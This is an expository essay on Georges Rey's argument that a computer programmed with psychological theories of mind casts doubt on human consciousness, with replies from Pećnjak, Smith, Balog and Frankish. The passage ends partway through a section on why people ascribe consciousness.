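# Georges Rey's argument from a programmed computer to doubt about consciousness

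## What Rey asked, and what is being doubted

Georges Rey's argument about consciousness supposes that a programmer takes psychologists' best theories of what goes on in a conscious mind, writes a program that does everything those theories require, and runs it on an ordinary desktop computer. The machine reasons, takes in information about its surroundings, keeps track of its own states and reports on them in English. Most people would still say it was not conscious. Rey asks what evidence anyone then has that human beings are. If these abilities are not enough to make the machine conscious, people must have something it lacks, and it is fair to ask how they know they have it.

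Rey is an American philosopher who took his doctorate at Harvard in 1978 and became a professor at the University of Maryland, where he is now emeritus. The university's *Georges Rey* page lists his 1997 book, *Contemporary Philosophy of Mind*, in which he defends a computational theory of mind as a way of dealing with irrationality, concepts, language and conscious experience. Philosophers usually use examples of machines that do clever things without being conscious to attack such theories. Rey thinks the theories are broadly right, and uses the example to cast doubt on consciousness instead.

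### Where the argument appeared

Rey first published the argument in *A reason for doubting the existence of consciousness* (1983, though some catalogues say 1982), a chapter of about forty pages in the third volume of *Consciousness and Self-Regulation*, edited by Richard Davidson, Gary Schwartz and D. H. Shapiro. His shorter *A question about consciousness* (1988) begins with David Hume's criticism of the soul. It appeared in *Perspectives on Mind*, followed by a reply from the philosopher David Woodruff Smith. Ned Block, Owen Flanagan and Güven Güzeldere reprinted the 1988 chapter in their anthology *The Nature of Consciousness* (1997). The Croatian philosopher Davor Pećnjak used that reprint when he reconstructed and criticised the argument in *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism* (2005).

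In between, Rey wrote a two-page commentary for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Reasons for doubting the existence of even epiphenomenal consciousness* (1991). An epiphenomenon is a by-product that other events cause but that causes nothing itself, much as a moving car's shadow has no effect on the car. Someone who finds nothing that consciousness causes may still hold that it exists as a by-product of the brain. As the title makes clear, Rey doubts that position too.

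The latest version is *Taking Consciousness Seriously-- as an Illusion* (2016), which Rey wrote for an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the work of the philosopher Keith Frankish. In it he distinguishes w-consciousness from s-consciousness, which makes it much easier to see what he doubts, but the distinction needs some background first.

### Minds as computations

Rey works within the computational theory of mind, the view that mental processes are computations over internal representations. The easiest example is mental arithmetic. Someone adding 17 and 25 represents the two numbers, applies a rule to the last digits, carries a one and ends up with a representation of 42. A pocket calculator is made of very different materials and may follow different steps, but it gets from the same inputs to the same output. Defenders of the theory think that perceiving, planning and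 deciding are also computations of this general kind, though far more complicated.

The theory goes naturally with functional criteria for telling one mental state from another. A functional criterion looks only at a state's causes, its effects and its relations to other states. For example, a hammer landing on a thumb causes a state that makes the person pull the hand away, swear, want the feeling to stop and handle hammers more carefully afterwards. By a functional criterion, any state that plays that role is pain, whatever it is made of. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) uses the same example to explain functionalism, the philosophical position that defines mental states by their roles rather than their physical make-up. Functionalists also define belief this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, they take a belief to be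 a state that certain circumstances cause, that interacts with other states, and that leads to behaviour depending on what else the person wants.

If the material is irrelevant, a machine can pass the test. A functionalist may be happy to accept this for pain and belief, but consciousness is harder. In *Rey cogitans*, his reply to Rey, Smith (1988) called consciousness "an embarrassment to functionalism", because it seems that something could fill whatever role a theorist assigns to a mental state without being conscious. He added that it would be convenient for the functionalist if someone could show that consciousness does not exist. Rey, a functionalist, had offered reasons for thinking so in the preceding chapter of the same volume.

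Philosophers have often raised the same difficulty with imaginary cases. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* describes several: a robot whose head is full of tiny agents that do the work of neurons, a hundred billion people who copy the organisation of a brain by exchanging radio signals, and the "philosophical zombie", which is functionally identical to a human being but has no inner experience. Rey's case requires much less imagination, because in 2016 he wrote about actual computational proposals in psychology and desktop computers that could run them. Readers can consider his example without first deciding whether zombies are possible.

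### Two meanings of "consciousness"

Most people would deny that the machine is conscious, but what they would be denying depends on what they mean by "conscious". Block, in *Concepts of Consciousness*, describes consciousness as a "mongrel concept", one word for several phenomena. He compares it with Aristotle's use of "velocity", which sometimes meant average speed and sometimes speed at an instant. Arguments go wrong when they use a premise about one phenomenon to draw a conclusion about another.

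Block also drew the distinction that most philosophers now use, between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to taste a raspberry. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. For example, a cook who sees that the milk is about to boil over can use that information to say so, turn down the heat and decide to use a bigger pan next time. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, count working memory, planning, reporting and decision-making among the capacities that belong to access consciousness.

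In ordinary life the two occur together, since the cook presumably also experiences white foam rising. Access is easiest to notice when it fails. Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, discusses a thirsty patient with blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. The patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block took the example from the psychologist Anthony Marcel and warned that it involves some poetic licence, because real patients perceive shapes in the blind area too poorly to pick out a glass. It still illustrates how information can get into a system without being available for the system to act on.

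Rey first set out the argument in a 1983 chapter, before Block drew this distinction, but Block's terms help to identify what the argument calls into doubt. Access consciousness is entirely functional, so a suitably programmed computer could have it. A sceptic who grants it to the computer has no reason to deny it to people, so the doubt must be about something other than access consciousness.

### What kind of eliminativism this is

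Philosophers usually classify Rey as an eliminativist about consciousness, a label that also covers two positions. Irvine and Sprevak distinguish entity eliminativists, who claim that a thing does not exist, from discourse eliminativists, who want serious science to stop using the concept, whether or not the thing exists.

A person can hold either position without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach, for example, denied that atoms exist but still wanted physicists to talk about them, because doing so was useful for making predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses weeds as the reverse case. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, because it depends on which plants people don't want in their gardens and doesn't match the natural kinds of plant. The same entry objects to calling the second position eliminativism, because a thing unfit for science may still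 be real.

Rey asks whether consciousness exists, as the titles of his 1983 chapter and 1991 commentary show. He is therefore an entity eliminativist, or close to one. He does not object to the word in general, and in 2016 he gave everyday talk of consciousness its own role outside science.

It is less clear how firmly Rey denies that consciousness exists. Irvine and Sprevak distinguish eliminativists, who answer "no" or "probably not" when asked whether a thing exists, from agnostics, who answer that we are in no position to know. A *reason for doubting* could support either answer. Pećnjak reads the 1997 reprint as a flat "no". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1983 and 1988 chapters make the milder suggestion that our ordinary notion of consciousness may correspond to no actual process. By 2016 Rey was calling s-consciousness an illusion, which is much stronger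 than doubt. It seems best to read the argument itself as an argument for doubt, and the denial as a further step.

The 2016 article also places Rey among the illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, and that what needs explaining is why it seems to. Illusionists deny much less than the best-known eliminativists, Paul and Patricia Churchland, who expect neuroscience to do away with beliefs and desires as well. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the Churchlands reject the relevant mental states altogether, while Frankish accepts that people have experiences but holds that they misdescribe them when they introspect.

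### The weak kind and the strong kind

A system has W-consciousness (for "weak") if it runs the right computations, those that carry out the processes of attention and internal awareness that psychologists describe. S-consciousness (for "strong") requires a further condition that people believe humans meet and computers running these computations do not. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to Rey and the other commentators, Frankish (2016) says that people have a powerful intuition that they meet this condition, but they have no independent test for it and no idea what it is, beyond its not being computational.

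A desktop computer running Rey's eight-component program is w-conscious simply because of what it does, and so are human beings. Rey accepts both claims but doubts that human beings are s-conscious.

A person eating a raspberry detects sugar and acid, notices the sharpness, compares it with last week's raspberries, wants another and says "these are good". Rey accepts all of this, and also that the person is aware of being in these states. Most people would add that there is also the felt quality of the taste, which a machine could lack even if it did all the same things. Rey questions whether there is any such further quality.

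W-consciousness and s-consciousness correspond only loosely to access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, because "phenomenal" is used in two ways. As SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness, illusions, and definitions* (2022) points out, some writers, especially scientists, use it for the way experience appears to the system that has it, and they take this appearance to be functional. Most philosophers use it for something that a functional account leaves out. Rey can accept phenomenal consciousness in the first sense, since it is a form of w-consciousness, but in the second sense it is s-consciousness, which his argument calls into doubt.

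Pećnjak notes that Rey intends his eight components to provide for thinking, sensing and self-reflection, so on Rey's view the computer in the example does think and sense. In *Intentionality Without Consciousness*, Rey defends the general claim that there can be thoughts about cats, colours and sounds, and thoughts about other thoughts, without any of them being at all conscious. His reason is that the grounds for attributing thoughts to something lie in what the thoughts explain, and those grounds don't depend on whether the thing is conscious. So someone who is sure that the desktop machine is not conscious can still agree that it has beliefs.

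The 1988 chapter opens with a comparison to Hume that has the same structure. As Rey restates it, Hume's criticism was that the idea of a simple soul, a part of the mind that stays the same through every change in a life, looks crude once we attend to the details of our mental lives. Accepting this criticism means giving up only the soul, since all those details remain. Rey adds that people seem to impose the soul on their diverse lives because they want a metaphysical basis for their special concern about their own futures and pasts. On his later explanation of why people believe in consciousness, that belief could also persist even if it were false.

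The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in "Quining Qualia", also from 1988. He defined qualia, the supposed felt qualities of experience, as indescribable, intrinsic, private and directly known to the person who has them, and argued that nothing fits that definition. Rey doesn't need such a definition, because he starts from what a computer could do and from people's refusal to call it conscious.

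Rey argues that an ordinary computer could do everything that psychological theories require of a conscious mind, yet most people would deny that it was conscious. He adds that the same theories explain human thought and behaviour without mentioning any further ingredient. He concludes that unless someone can produce other evidence that humans have such an ingredient, there is reason to doubt that they do.

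## The program, component by component

Rey introduces the program's eight components over several pages as he works through proposals about what makes a mind conscious. Pećnjak collected the list below from four separate pages of the 1997 reprint and slightly changed some of the wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the same strategy to both the 1983 and 1988 chapters.

| Component | Proposed mark of consciousness |
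|---|---|
| 1. A logic with words such as "I" and "now" | Thinking |
| 2. Rules for weighing evidence and choosing among hypotheses | Thinking |
| 3. Decision theory, with some basic preferences | Thinking about what to do |
| 4. Transducers for input | Sensing |
| 5. Devices for output | Acting |
| 6. The "recursive believer system" | Self-monitoring |
| 7. Enough English to describe its own states | Report |
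| 8. The Cartesian intuition | Certainty about oneself |

### Thinking, sensing and acting

The logic serves as the machine's internal language. It has an alphabet of symbols, formation rules that determine which strings of symbols are sentences, and transformation rules that determine which sentences follow from which. The logic is quantified, so it can express "every plate in the kitchen is clean" as well as "this plate is clean", and modal, so it can express what might or must be so. Rey adds indexicals, words like "I" and "now" that refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. A machine needs these to act. Without them, a robot could store the sentence "Unit 7 has its arm on a hot plate" and do nothing about it, because it couldn't record that it was Unit 7.

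Deduction only yields what the stored sentences already imply, so the machine also needs a way to learn. The program therefore has an inductive logic, which measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It also has a stock of hypotheses and a "reasonable" function for choosing among them when it receives input. The quotation marks are in the original list, and defining what counts as reasonable would be most of the difficulty of writing the program on a large scale.

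The machine uses decision theory to choose an act based on its hypotheses and preferences. The programmer has to supply some basic preferences, which the machine doesn't derive from anything else. Transducers turn physical conditions such as heat and light into signals the machine can use, and output devices turn its decisions into movement.

In Rey's description, the transducers produce "observation" sentences. The machine works out what each hypothesis predicts, compares the predictions with the observations and selects the hypotheses that match best. It then passes those hypotheses to the decision theory, which produces a description of the most preferred act, and the output devices carry out that act.

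### A run with a hot plate

The following run is an illustration with invented numbers. A robot has just rested its arm on a metal plate, and a heat sensor in the arm fires. Beforehand, the machine gave "the plate is hot" a probability of 0.2. The sensor fires with probability 0.9 if the plate is hot and 0.1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

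(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Withdrawing the arm carries a penalty of 1, leaving it on a hot plate carries a penalty of 10, and leaving it on a cool plate carries none. The expected penalty for leaving it in place is about 6.9, so the machine withdraws it.

With these values, the robot would have withdrawn its arm even without a sensor reading, because staying had an expected loss of 2 at the original probability of 0.2. But its action still depends on what it senses. If it had checked the sensor and found it silent, the probability would have dropped to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. The expected loss from staying would then have been about 0.3, so the robot would have left its arm in place.

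Rey's outline requires hypotheses to match observations but doesn't specify a method, so Bayes' rule is only one option. So far the machine has a belief about the plate but none about itself.

### Self-monitoring, report and certainty

A recursive system can apply an operation to its own results. Once the robot has stored "the plate is hot", the believer system can add "I believe that the plate is hot", and then another sentence about that belief. Pećnjak notes that this lets the machine monitor its own states, report on them and possibly modify them. For instance, it might find that it had often believed plates were hot when they were cool, and give its sensor less weight.

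This component is a response to theories that a state is conscious because the mind monitors it or has a thought about it. Rey pointed out in 1983 that ordinary computers already scan their own states, and nobody thinks this makes them conscious. For example, a laptop monitors its own condition when it detects a failing battery and displays a warning.

In the 1988 chapter Rey proposed, more specifically, that the states a system can introspect are those stored at certain addresses in its memory, which it doesn't always consult when it acts without speaking. This would help explain why people can be wrong about their own reasons, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977. The robot could make the same mistake if a fast reflex pulled its arm away before "the plate is hot" reached the memory it uses for reports. The robot would later give that belief as its reason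 for moving.

The machine's English only has to be good enough to describe the states that the first six components produce, but those states must reliably cause the descriptions. The robot qualifies if it prints "I think the plate is hot" because its believer system has registered that belief, and prints something different when the plate is cool. A recording that plays the same sentence every ten minutes doesn't qualify.

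Rey adds the Cartesian intuition, named after Descartes, to answer the objection that the machine still lacks the certainty people have about their own minds. The machine can think that there is "nothing easier for me to know than my own mind" and insist that no theory or instrument could give it reason to doubt that it is conscious. A programmer could do this by giving "I am conscious" a probability of 1. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower that probability, because the alternative starts at 0 and stays there. At the end of the run, the robot withdraws its arm, reports that it believes the plate is hot and, if asked, insists that it is conscious.

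The reliability requirement applies only to the states that the first six components produce. The Cartesian intuition need not be a reliable sign of anything, so the machine would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was.

### Sensations as sentences

The list has no separate component for sensations, and a robot's ability to detect heat may seem very different from feeling a burn. Rey addressed this in "Sensational Sentences", a chapter from the early 1990s that builds on the hypothesis that people think in a language of thought, an internal code with its own sentences. According to Rey, to have a sensation is to produce one of these sentences and process it in a special way.

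The processing has to distinguish a sensation from a judgement with much the same content. Suppose an operator types "the plate is hot" and the robot believes it. The robot may then withdraw its arm without having sensed any heat. When its heat sensor fires, the sensor produces the internal sentence directly. The sentence might keep coming for as long as the arm stays on the plate, even if the robot has concluded that the sensor is broken, and it might interrupt whatever else the robot is doing. A programmer could build in all these differences. Rey hoped that a computational theory could capture the difference between perceiving and judging in roughly this way, along with whatever is worth capturing in talk of "what it's like".

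McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, uses a similar idea to address the old puzzle of how a pain can be in the toe if it is a state of neurons in the brain. McDermott answers that this is a pseudoproblem if the brain is a computer. The signal from the toe specifies both that it is a pain and where the pain is, and experience is an aspect of how the brain processes such signals. The brain doesn't need a second process to become aware of them. Similarly, the robot's heat signal could carry the information "left arm" without anything in the processor getting hot.

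There are two ways to develop Rey's proposal. A sentence might count as a sensation because of how the system processes it, which is a standard functionalist view, or because of what it represents, such as heat in the left arm. Either way, the machine could have sensations in Rey's sense. He concedes that such computational accounts leave people unsatisfied, both as descriptions of how experience seems and as a basis for moral concern, but he doesn't think this dissatisfaction alone is a reason to give them up as explanations.

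### Could anyone run it?

A toy version would be easy to write and could run on any laptop. The robot needs a few dozen sentences, two hypotheses about the plate, a short table of how bad each outcome would be, and some English phrases with blanks to fill in.

A version with the range of a human mind is much harder to build. If the machine kept a separate probability for every combination of answers to *n* yes-or-no questions, it would need 2ⁿ probabilities. Thirty questions would require just over a billion, and three hundred would require more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence of quantified logic, whether it follows from given premises. The machine therefore has to stop searching at some point and act on what it has found.

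People have to do the same, so neither limit rules out a machine with human range. But because of these limits, the "reasonable" function has to pick out a few hypotheses worth considering from an enormous number, and the list doesn't explain how. Present-day AI systems handle much of this, mostly by learning from data rather than following explicit rules like Rey's.

Rey later made attention part of w-consciousness, but the list contains no mechanism for it. The toy robot hardly needs one, since it has only one sensor. A machine with cameras, microphones and a hundred tasks would need a rule for deciding which observation sentences to deal with first, but programmers know how to write such rules.

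It is less clear which version Rey's argument needs. The toy version is enough against a theory that defines consciousness as self-monitoring, or as having thoughts about one's own thoughts. Such a definition sets no minimum amount of either, so anyone who accepts it must call the toy robot conscious or add a further requirement.

Rey wants to say that the theories that describe the machine also account for human thought and behaviour, but a robot that knows about one plate does little to support that. A critic could also say that people refuse to call the robot conscious simply because it does so little. They might feel differently about a machine that could bring up a child. Such a machine would be a much fairer comparison with human beings, but it would no longer be obvious that people would deny it was conscious.

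So Rey needs people to be as confident about the full-scale machine as they are about the toy. I think the best argument for this is that a bigger program is still a program.

People who deny that the toy robot is conscious because it only runs a program should say the same about the larger machine. But if their reason is that the robot is so simple, their verdict on it is a poor guide to the larger machine.

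### Two forces with the same equation

Pećnjak accepts that a person and a machine might fit the same computational description, but denies that this makes them alike in every respect. The example comes from physics. Newton's law for the gravitational force between two masses and Coulomb's law for the electrostatic force between two charges have the same form:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

In the formulas for both gravity and electrostatic attraction, the force is a constant multiplied by two quantities and divided by the square of the distance between the bodies. Nobody could tell which force a formula of this form described without knowing what the letters stand for, but nobody concludes that the two forces are the same.

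Two computers can add the same numbers by different procedures, and even when they run the same program, the electric currents inside them may differ. Pećnjak points out that Rey's eight conditions are very general, so many devices could satisfy them. A person and the robot might both satisfy the conditions but differ at a lower level of description, and under a more refined theory, consciousness might depend on that difference.

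Pećnjak is right that a shared description doesn't prove two things are the same. But Rey can answer that physicists have independent ways to tell gravity and the electrostatic force apart. For example, like charges repel, while masses attract. A rubbed balloon stuck to a wall will fall if its charge is removed, although its mass hardly changes. Pećnjak grants that the differences between the forces soon become evident, but suggests that differences may take longer to appear in something as complicated as a mind.

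The critic therefore needs a comparable test for consciousness. People can give a blood sample and the robot can't, but that has no bearing on consciousness unless there is already some reason to connect consciousness with blood. A test of ability has a different problem. If people can do something that the robot can't, a programmer can try to add a ninth component that does it, and those who thought the robot was not conscious may well still think so. Pećnjak doesn't offer a suitable test, and holds that whatever anyone can observe of another creature, scientifically or otherwise, is not consciousness itself. Without such a test, the comparison with gravity shows only that people could have something the machine lacks, whereas Rey asked what reason anyone has to think that people do have it.

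## From the program to the doubt, and the replies

Rey's argument turns on three claims that cannot all be true:

- (A) Whatever makes human beings conscious, if anything does, the program has it too.
- (B) A computer running the program is not conscious.
- (C) Human beings are conscious.

If C is true, something makes human beings conscious. If A is also true, the program has it too, so a computer running the program is conscious and B is false. Any two of the claims can be true together. Rey accepts A and B, and avoids the contradiction by concluding that nothing makes human beings conscious.

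"Conscious" has to mean the same thing in all three claims. If it means w-conscious, B is false, since Rey counts the computer as w-conscious. If it means s-conscious, most people accept B, and so does Rey. He also accepts A, so he doubts C. On his view, the owner and the computer are both w-conscious, and neither is s-conscious.

### Why consciousness seems to explain nothing

Pećnjak describes the step from the machine to human beings as an appeal to parsimony, the principle that a theory shouldn't assume more than it needs. Suppose someone says that a spirit hands out the cans in one of two identical vending machines. If an engineer finds that a motor and a spring deliver the cans in both, the cans are no evidence of a spirit in either.

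Rey reasons about consciousness in the same way. The computational theory explains how the robot gets from a heat signal to moving its arm and reporting that the plate is hot. If the theory also explains why a person pulls a hand away and swears, that behavior is no evidence that the person has something the robot lacks.

Rey could have argued from the theory alone, but the computer makes the argument harder to reject. Psychologists use words like "notice" and "attend", and a reader may suspect that these words already assume consciousness. A programmer can't rely on anyone's understanding of "notice" and has to write out every step, so if the program works, it needed nothing beyond those steps.

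The theory has to be true of people, because a machine could behave like them but work differently. A quartz watch runs without a mainspring, but that doesn't show that a mechanical watch has none, since a mainspring drives its hands. Rey therefore needs psychologists to find out how human minds work and to find only computation. Eight general components are far from showing that, so the doubt is only as strong as the evidence that psychologists will find this.

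Smith did allow that someone might show that being conscious changes what a mental state does. If so, a programmer who leaves consciousness out should find that the program goes wrong somewhere.

In 1991, Rey doubted the view that consciousness exists as a by-product of the brain but causes nothing. If consciousness causes nothing, it doesn't cause anyone to believe in it, and people would be just as convinced that they were conscious if they weren't.

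### What the program might leave out

Anyone who wants to keep both B and C has to reject A and say that the program lacks something. One candidate is biology, since the robot isn't alive and has no neurons. As with the blood sample, a defender of this reply needs a reason to connect neurons with consciousness. Brain damage changes what people experience, but it also changes the computations their brains carry out, so it fits either view.

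Pećnjak suggests that psychologists' theories may simply be unfinished. New instruments can reveal things nobody had counted as data, and later theories may include consciousness. He also borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that different theories can represent different aspects of the same reality. The computational theory might then be right about one aspect of the mind and leave out the rest. Rey can accept all of this, since a possible future theory isn't yet a reason to believe in consciousness.

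Pećnjak himself suggests that what is missing is felt quality. He contrasts dreamless sleep, which is like nothing for the sleeper, with a vivid walk through an art gallery. He says there is no such contrast for a car, because being parked in a garage with its computers off and being on a motorway with them running are both like nothing for the car. Computation can therefore go on without any felt quality, though some computations in people may have one.

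This leads to his objection that a person and a machine can both say "I am conscious" with complete conviction and be talking about different things. According to Pećnjak, the machine refers only to a string of symbols in its own workings, while the person may also refer to a felt quality. If so, the machine's use of the same words doesn't show that the person is mistaken.

Pećnjak is right that matching words needn't have matching referents. Two children might each say "my friend is under the bed" when one has a friend hiding there and the other has an imaginary friend. But both friends could be imaginary, and Rey suggests the same about consciousness. We can't know that the person's words refer to a felt quality unless we first know that the quality exists. Pećnjak claims only that they might refer to one, and he thinks this possibility is reason enough to keep looking for an explanation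 of consciousness.

### Two costs of an extra condition

In *Taking Consciousness Seriously*, Rey (2016) argues that belief in s-consciousness invites scepticism about oneself and "unwanted analgesia". Both problems come from separating the extra condition, which nobody can specify or test for, from everything a person thinks and does.

Ordinary scepticism about other minds takes one's own mind for granted. But if s-consciousness is something over and above all the computations in the brain, the doubt applies to one's own mind too. Imagine that Anna lost this extra condition last night while all her computations stayed the same. This morning she would smell the coffee, want some, and believe as firmly as ever that she was s-conscious. She therefore can't use that belief to determine whether she lost it.

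Rey can count this as a drawback even though he wants people to doubt that they are s-conscious. Many people believe in s-consciousness because they feel certain of it in their own case. If their own idea of what it is undermines that certainty, they lose their main reason for believing in it.

Analgesia is the absence of pain in someone who is awake. "Unwanted analgesia" is most naturally understood through a case in which a dentist tests a patient for the extra condition and finds that he doesn't have it. The patient still flinches at the drill, begs for an injection and dreads his next visit. If real pain requires s-consciousness, he is not in pain and the dentist doesn't need to give him an anaesthetic, a conclusion few patients would accept.

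The problem is worst for people who choose a biological condition for consciousness, because a dentist could test whether a patient meets it. They can reply that if the patient feels nothing, the drilling doesn't hurt him, whatever he says. This reply is consistent, but it means that nothing the patient says, wants or remembers could show that he needed the injection, which a cautious dentist would give him anyway.

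### Calling the machine conscious

Pećnjak also suggests reversing the argument. Humans are undoubtedly conscious, and the eight conditions are enough to explain human thought and behaviour, so electronic devices that meet those conditions must be conscious too. This keeps A and C and gives up B.

The reversed argument is as valid as Rey's, and it is attractive because most people are surer that they are conscious than that a computer isn't. Frankish gives a further reason to be unsure about the computer, arguing that since nobody can say what it takes to be s-conscious, nobody can rule out that s-consciousness is entirely a matter of function and behaviour.

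But giving up B is hard to accept if the program can be very small. The toy robot, with its few dozen sentences and single heat sensor, would be conscious. Copying its program onto a thousand laptops might create a thousand conscious beings, and a school computing class could make one in an afternoon. Someone who finds this absurd can require more than the simplest version of the eight components, such as more senses or a longer memory, but would then have to say how much more is needed and why. They could also say that consciousness comes in degrees and that the robot has very little of it.

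Rey may have to accept part of this consequence too. As SelfAwarePatterns reports, he speculated in 2016 that some existing simulations of pain might be real pain if w-consciousness is the only kind there is. So Rey and someone who gives up B can agree that the robot has everything its owner has. But the person who gives up B thinks that pain has a further felt quality in both of them, while Rey thinks it has none in either.

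### The evidence of one's own mind

Smith's reply to Rey, *Rey cogitans*, defends C. The title is a pun on *res cogitans*, Descartes's term for a thinking thing, and in the subtitle Smith calls consciousness unquestionable. Descartes argued that people who doubt everything still can't doubt that they are thinking, because doubting is a kind of thinking. A Cartesian can similarly reply that Rey's doubt about consciousness refutes itself, because it is a conscious thought.

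Rey can agree that doubting is thinking, but he denies that all thinking is conscious. The robot could give "I am conscious" a probability of 0.5 and look for more evidence. It would then be doubting, at least in Rey's sense, and most people would still say that it wasn't conscious. So the Cartesian argument proves that the doubter thinks, but not that it is conscious.

Many philosophers think C needs no argument. Irvine and Sprevak quote John Searle: "Surely no sane person could deny the existence of feelings." Rey answers this kind of appeal with his eighth component, the Cartesian intuition. The machine would be as certain as Searle and say so as firmly. If it can be that certain without being s-conscious, certainty alone doesn't show that anyone is s-conscious.

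Rey's argument works against people who offer their certainty as proof, but they may have better evidence. A dreamer can be sure that she is awake, yet people who are awake still know that they are. A believer in s-consciousness can likewise say that the machine has only the certainty, while she has both the certainty and the pain that causes it. Rey begs the question if he replies that she too has only the certainty, but she also begs the question if she cites the felt quality of her pain against him, since that is what he doubts.

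Rey asks for neutral evidence in this dispute and says there is none. The believer may not see why she should need any, since a person alone in a room can know what she saw there even if she can't convince anyone else.

Irvine and Sprevak set out an argument that even the person having an experience knows less about it than she thinks. A surgeon operates on a woman called Lara while she is asleep, and when she wakes up, things that used to look blue look yellow. Either her colour experiences have changed, or only her memories of earlier ones have. She can't tell which by introspection, because things would seem the same to her in both cases. A brain scan would help only if she knew whether colour experience comes before or after the brain draws on memory, and she has no way to find out. The conclusion is that felt qualities have no effects that anyone could detect separately, so there is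 no good reason to believe in them.

Irvine and Sprevak also give the believer a reply. Someone looking at green grass, grey rock and blue sky can tell the colours apart without comparing them with anything remembered, so she seems to know something about her present experience. That seems right, but a robot with a camera can also tell the colours apart, so the believer still has to show that the person uses a felt quality to do it.

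Puškarić (2005), in *Rey and the Projectivist Account*, takes a different route to C, arguing that if introspection is fallible, it must sometimes be right, so at least some phenomenal states exist. But introspection could be right about many things and still be wrong every time it reports a felt quality. Witnesses in witch trials were presumably right about many everyday matters, but none had ever seen a witch cast a spell.

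Puškarić's paper appeared in the same 2005 journal issue as Pećnjak's. Prijić-Samaržija and Baccarini write in *Georges Rey's Philosophy in Croatian Journal of Philosophy, Vol.V, No. 15* that the issue grew out of a symposium on Rey's work in Rijeka in May 2004, and that Rey commented on the other philosophers' papers. His comments appeared in the issue as "Replies to Critics".

In the parsimony step, Rey asked which phenomena would go unexplained without consciousness. Pećnjak's most direct challenge is that consciousness itself needs explaining. He argues that people want to know why some of their thinking and sensing is conscious, and that nobody brought in consciousness to explain thinking or sensing. Similarly, people believe in the northern lights because they have seen them, whether or not the lights explain anything else.

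This is a good reply if people observe consciousness the way they observe the northern lights. But people also used to think they could see the sun moving round the earth, and astronomers explained why it looked that way without a moving sun. Frankish argues similarly about consciousness. He says that a theory needs to explain what people call conscious experience, and that it is an open question whether this involves felt qualities or only the illusion of them. He thinks the objection that illusionists deny the very thing they should explain begs the question.

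Pećnjak admits that his objections don't establish beyond reasonable doubt that consciousness exists. He hopes only to give reasons for doubting that it doesn't exist. Such reasons are a fair reply to someone who flatly denies consciousness, but they are compatible with the milder doubt Rey expressed in the 1980s.

### Can consciousness merely seem to exist?

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues that the comparison with illusions like the sun's motion fails. The sun can seem to move without moving, but for experiences, she says, appearance and reality are the same. When someone notices that they are angry, their awareness partly consists of the anger itself, so it makes no sense for them to say that they are aware of what appears to be anger but that there is no such experience.

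A programmer could build something like this into the robot. Its reports about itself could contain the actual heat signal, much as a quotation contains the words it quotes. The robot could then never report a heat signal without having one, but that wouldn't show that the signal felt like anything. Containment guarantees that the state exists, and Rey accepts that people have such states. To conclude that the state has a felt quality, Balog needs the premise that an experience must be as it appears, which illusionists reject.

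Balog replies that this kind of doubt is hard to limit to consciousness. If people can be wrong about an experience they are attending to, perhaps they can also be wrong about what they are thinking, and then they can't rely on any argument. She says an illusionist who wants to limit the doubt this way has to explain why thoughts are different. Rey has at least part of an answer, since he thinks explanations of behaviour give independent grounds for attributing thoughts to people.

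Balog has a separate answer to the parsimony step. She is a physicalist who thinks that felt qualities exist and are physical. She suggests that they seem to be missing from scientific descriptions because the concepts people use in introspection are isolated from the concepts of science. A chemist can explain everything a puddle does by talking about H2O, but that gives no reason to doubt that water exists, because water is H2O. Pain might likewise appear in a complete theory of the mind under another name.

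If Balog is right, a theory can cover feelings without using the word "feeling". But this doesn't settle which of the three claims to give up. If pain is a particular kind of neural state, the computer lacks it and A is false, whereas if pain is a computation, the computer has it and B is false.

Balog also asks how people could have formed the concept of a felt quality if nothing had ever had one. People could form the concept of a unicorn because they had seen horses and horns, but the concept of what pain feels like doesn't seem to be built from simpler parts. Frankish has suggested that such concepts might get their content from their role in mental processing, including their links to other concepts and to behaviour. Balog calls this "little more than hand-waving".

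The same problem arises for the robot. If it isn't s-conscious but still understands the sentence "I am conscious" as people do, then a concept of s-consciousness can get its content without any s-consciousness, as Frankish needs. If it doesn't understand the sentence, it is only printing the words and doesn't share people's certainty, so Rey can't use the eighth component to answer the Cartesian. Rey therefore needs the robot to understand the sentence, and he needs to explain where the idea of s-consciousness comes from.

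## Why people ascribe consciousness, and what follows for AI systems

In his 2016 article, Rey traces the belief in s-consciousness to people's innate, involuntary responses to things that look and act like fellow human beings, such as wincing when a stranger traps a finger in a car door. People project these responses onto whatever set them off, as if they had detected a special property there. Similarly, a person who gags on sour milk thinks of the disgustingness as a feature of the milk, although the milk doesn't disgust a fly.

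Projection would explain how people could have the idea of s-consciousness even if nothing had ever been s-conscious. People get the idea of disgustingness from their reactions to certain foods, and they could get the idea of s-consciousness from their reactions to one another. A robot without these reactions might not understand "I am conscious" as people do, but if the reactions are computational, a programmer can add them.

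The account explains ascriptions of consciousness to other people better than ascriptions to oneself. Frankish reports Rey's observation that people are as convinced of others' s-consciousness as of their own. Nobody can introspect another person's mind, so people must apply the concept partly in response to behaviour, and perhaps to signs of life. But a woman lying in the dark with toothache is certain of her pain without looking at anything that resembles a human being.

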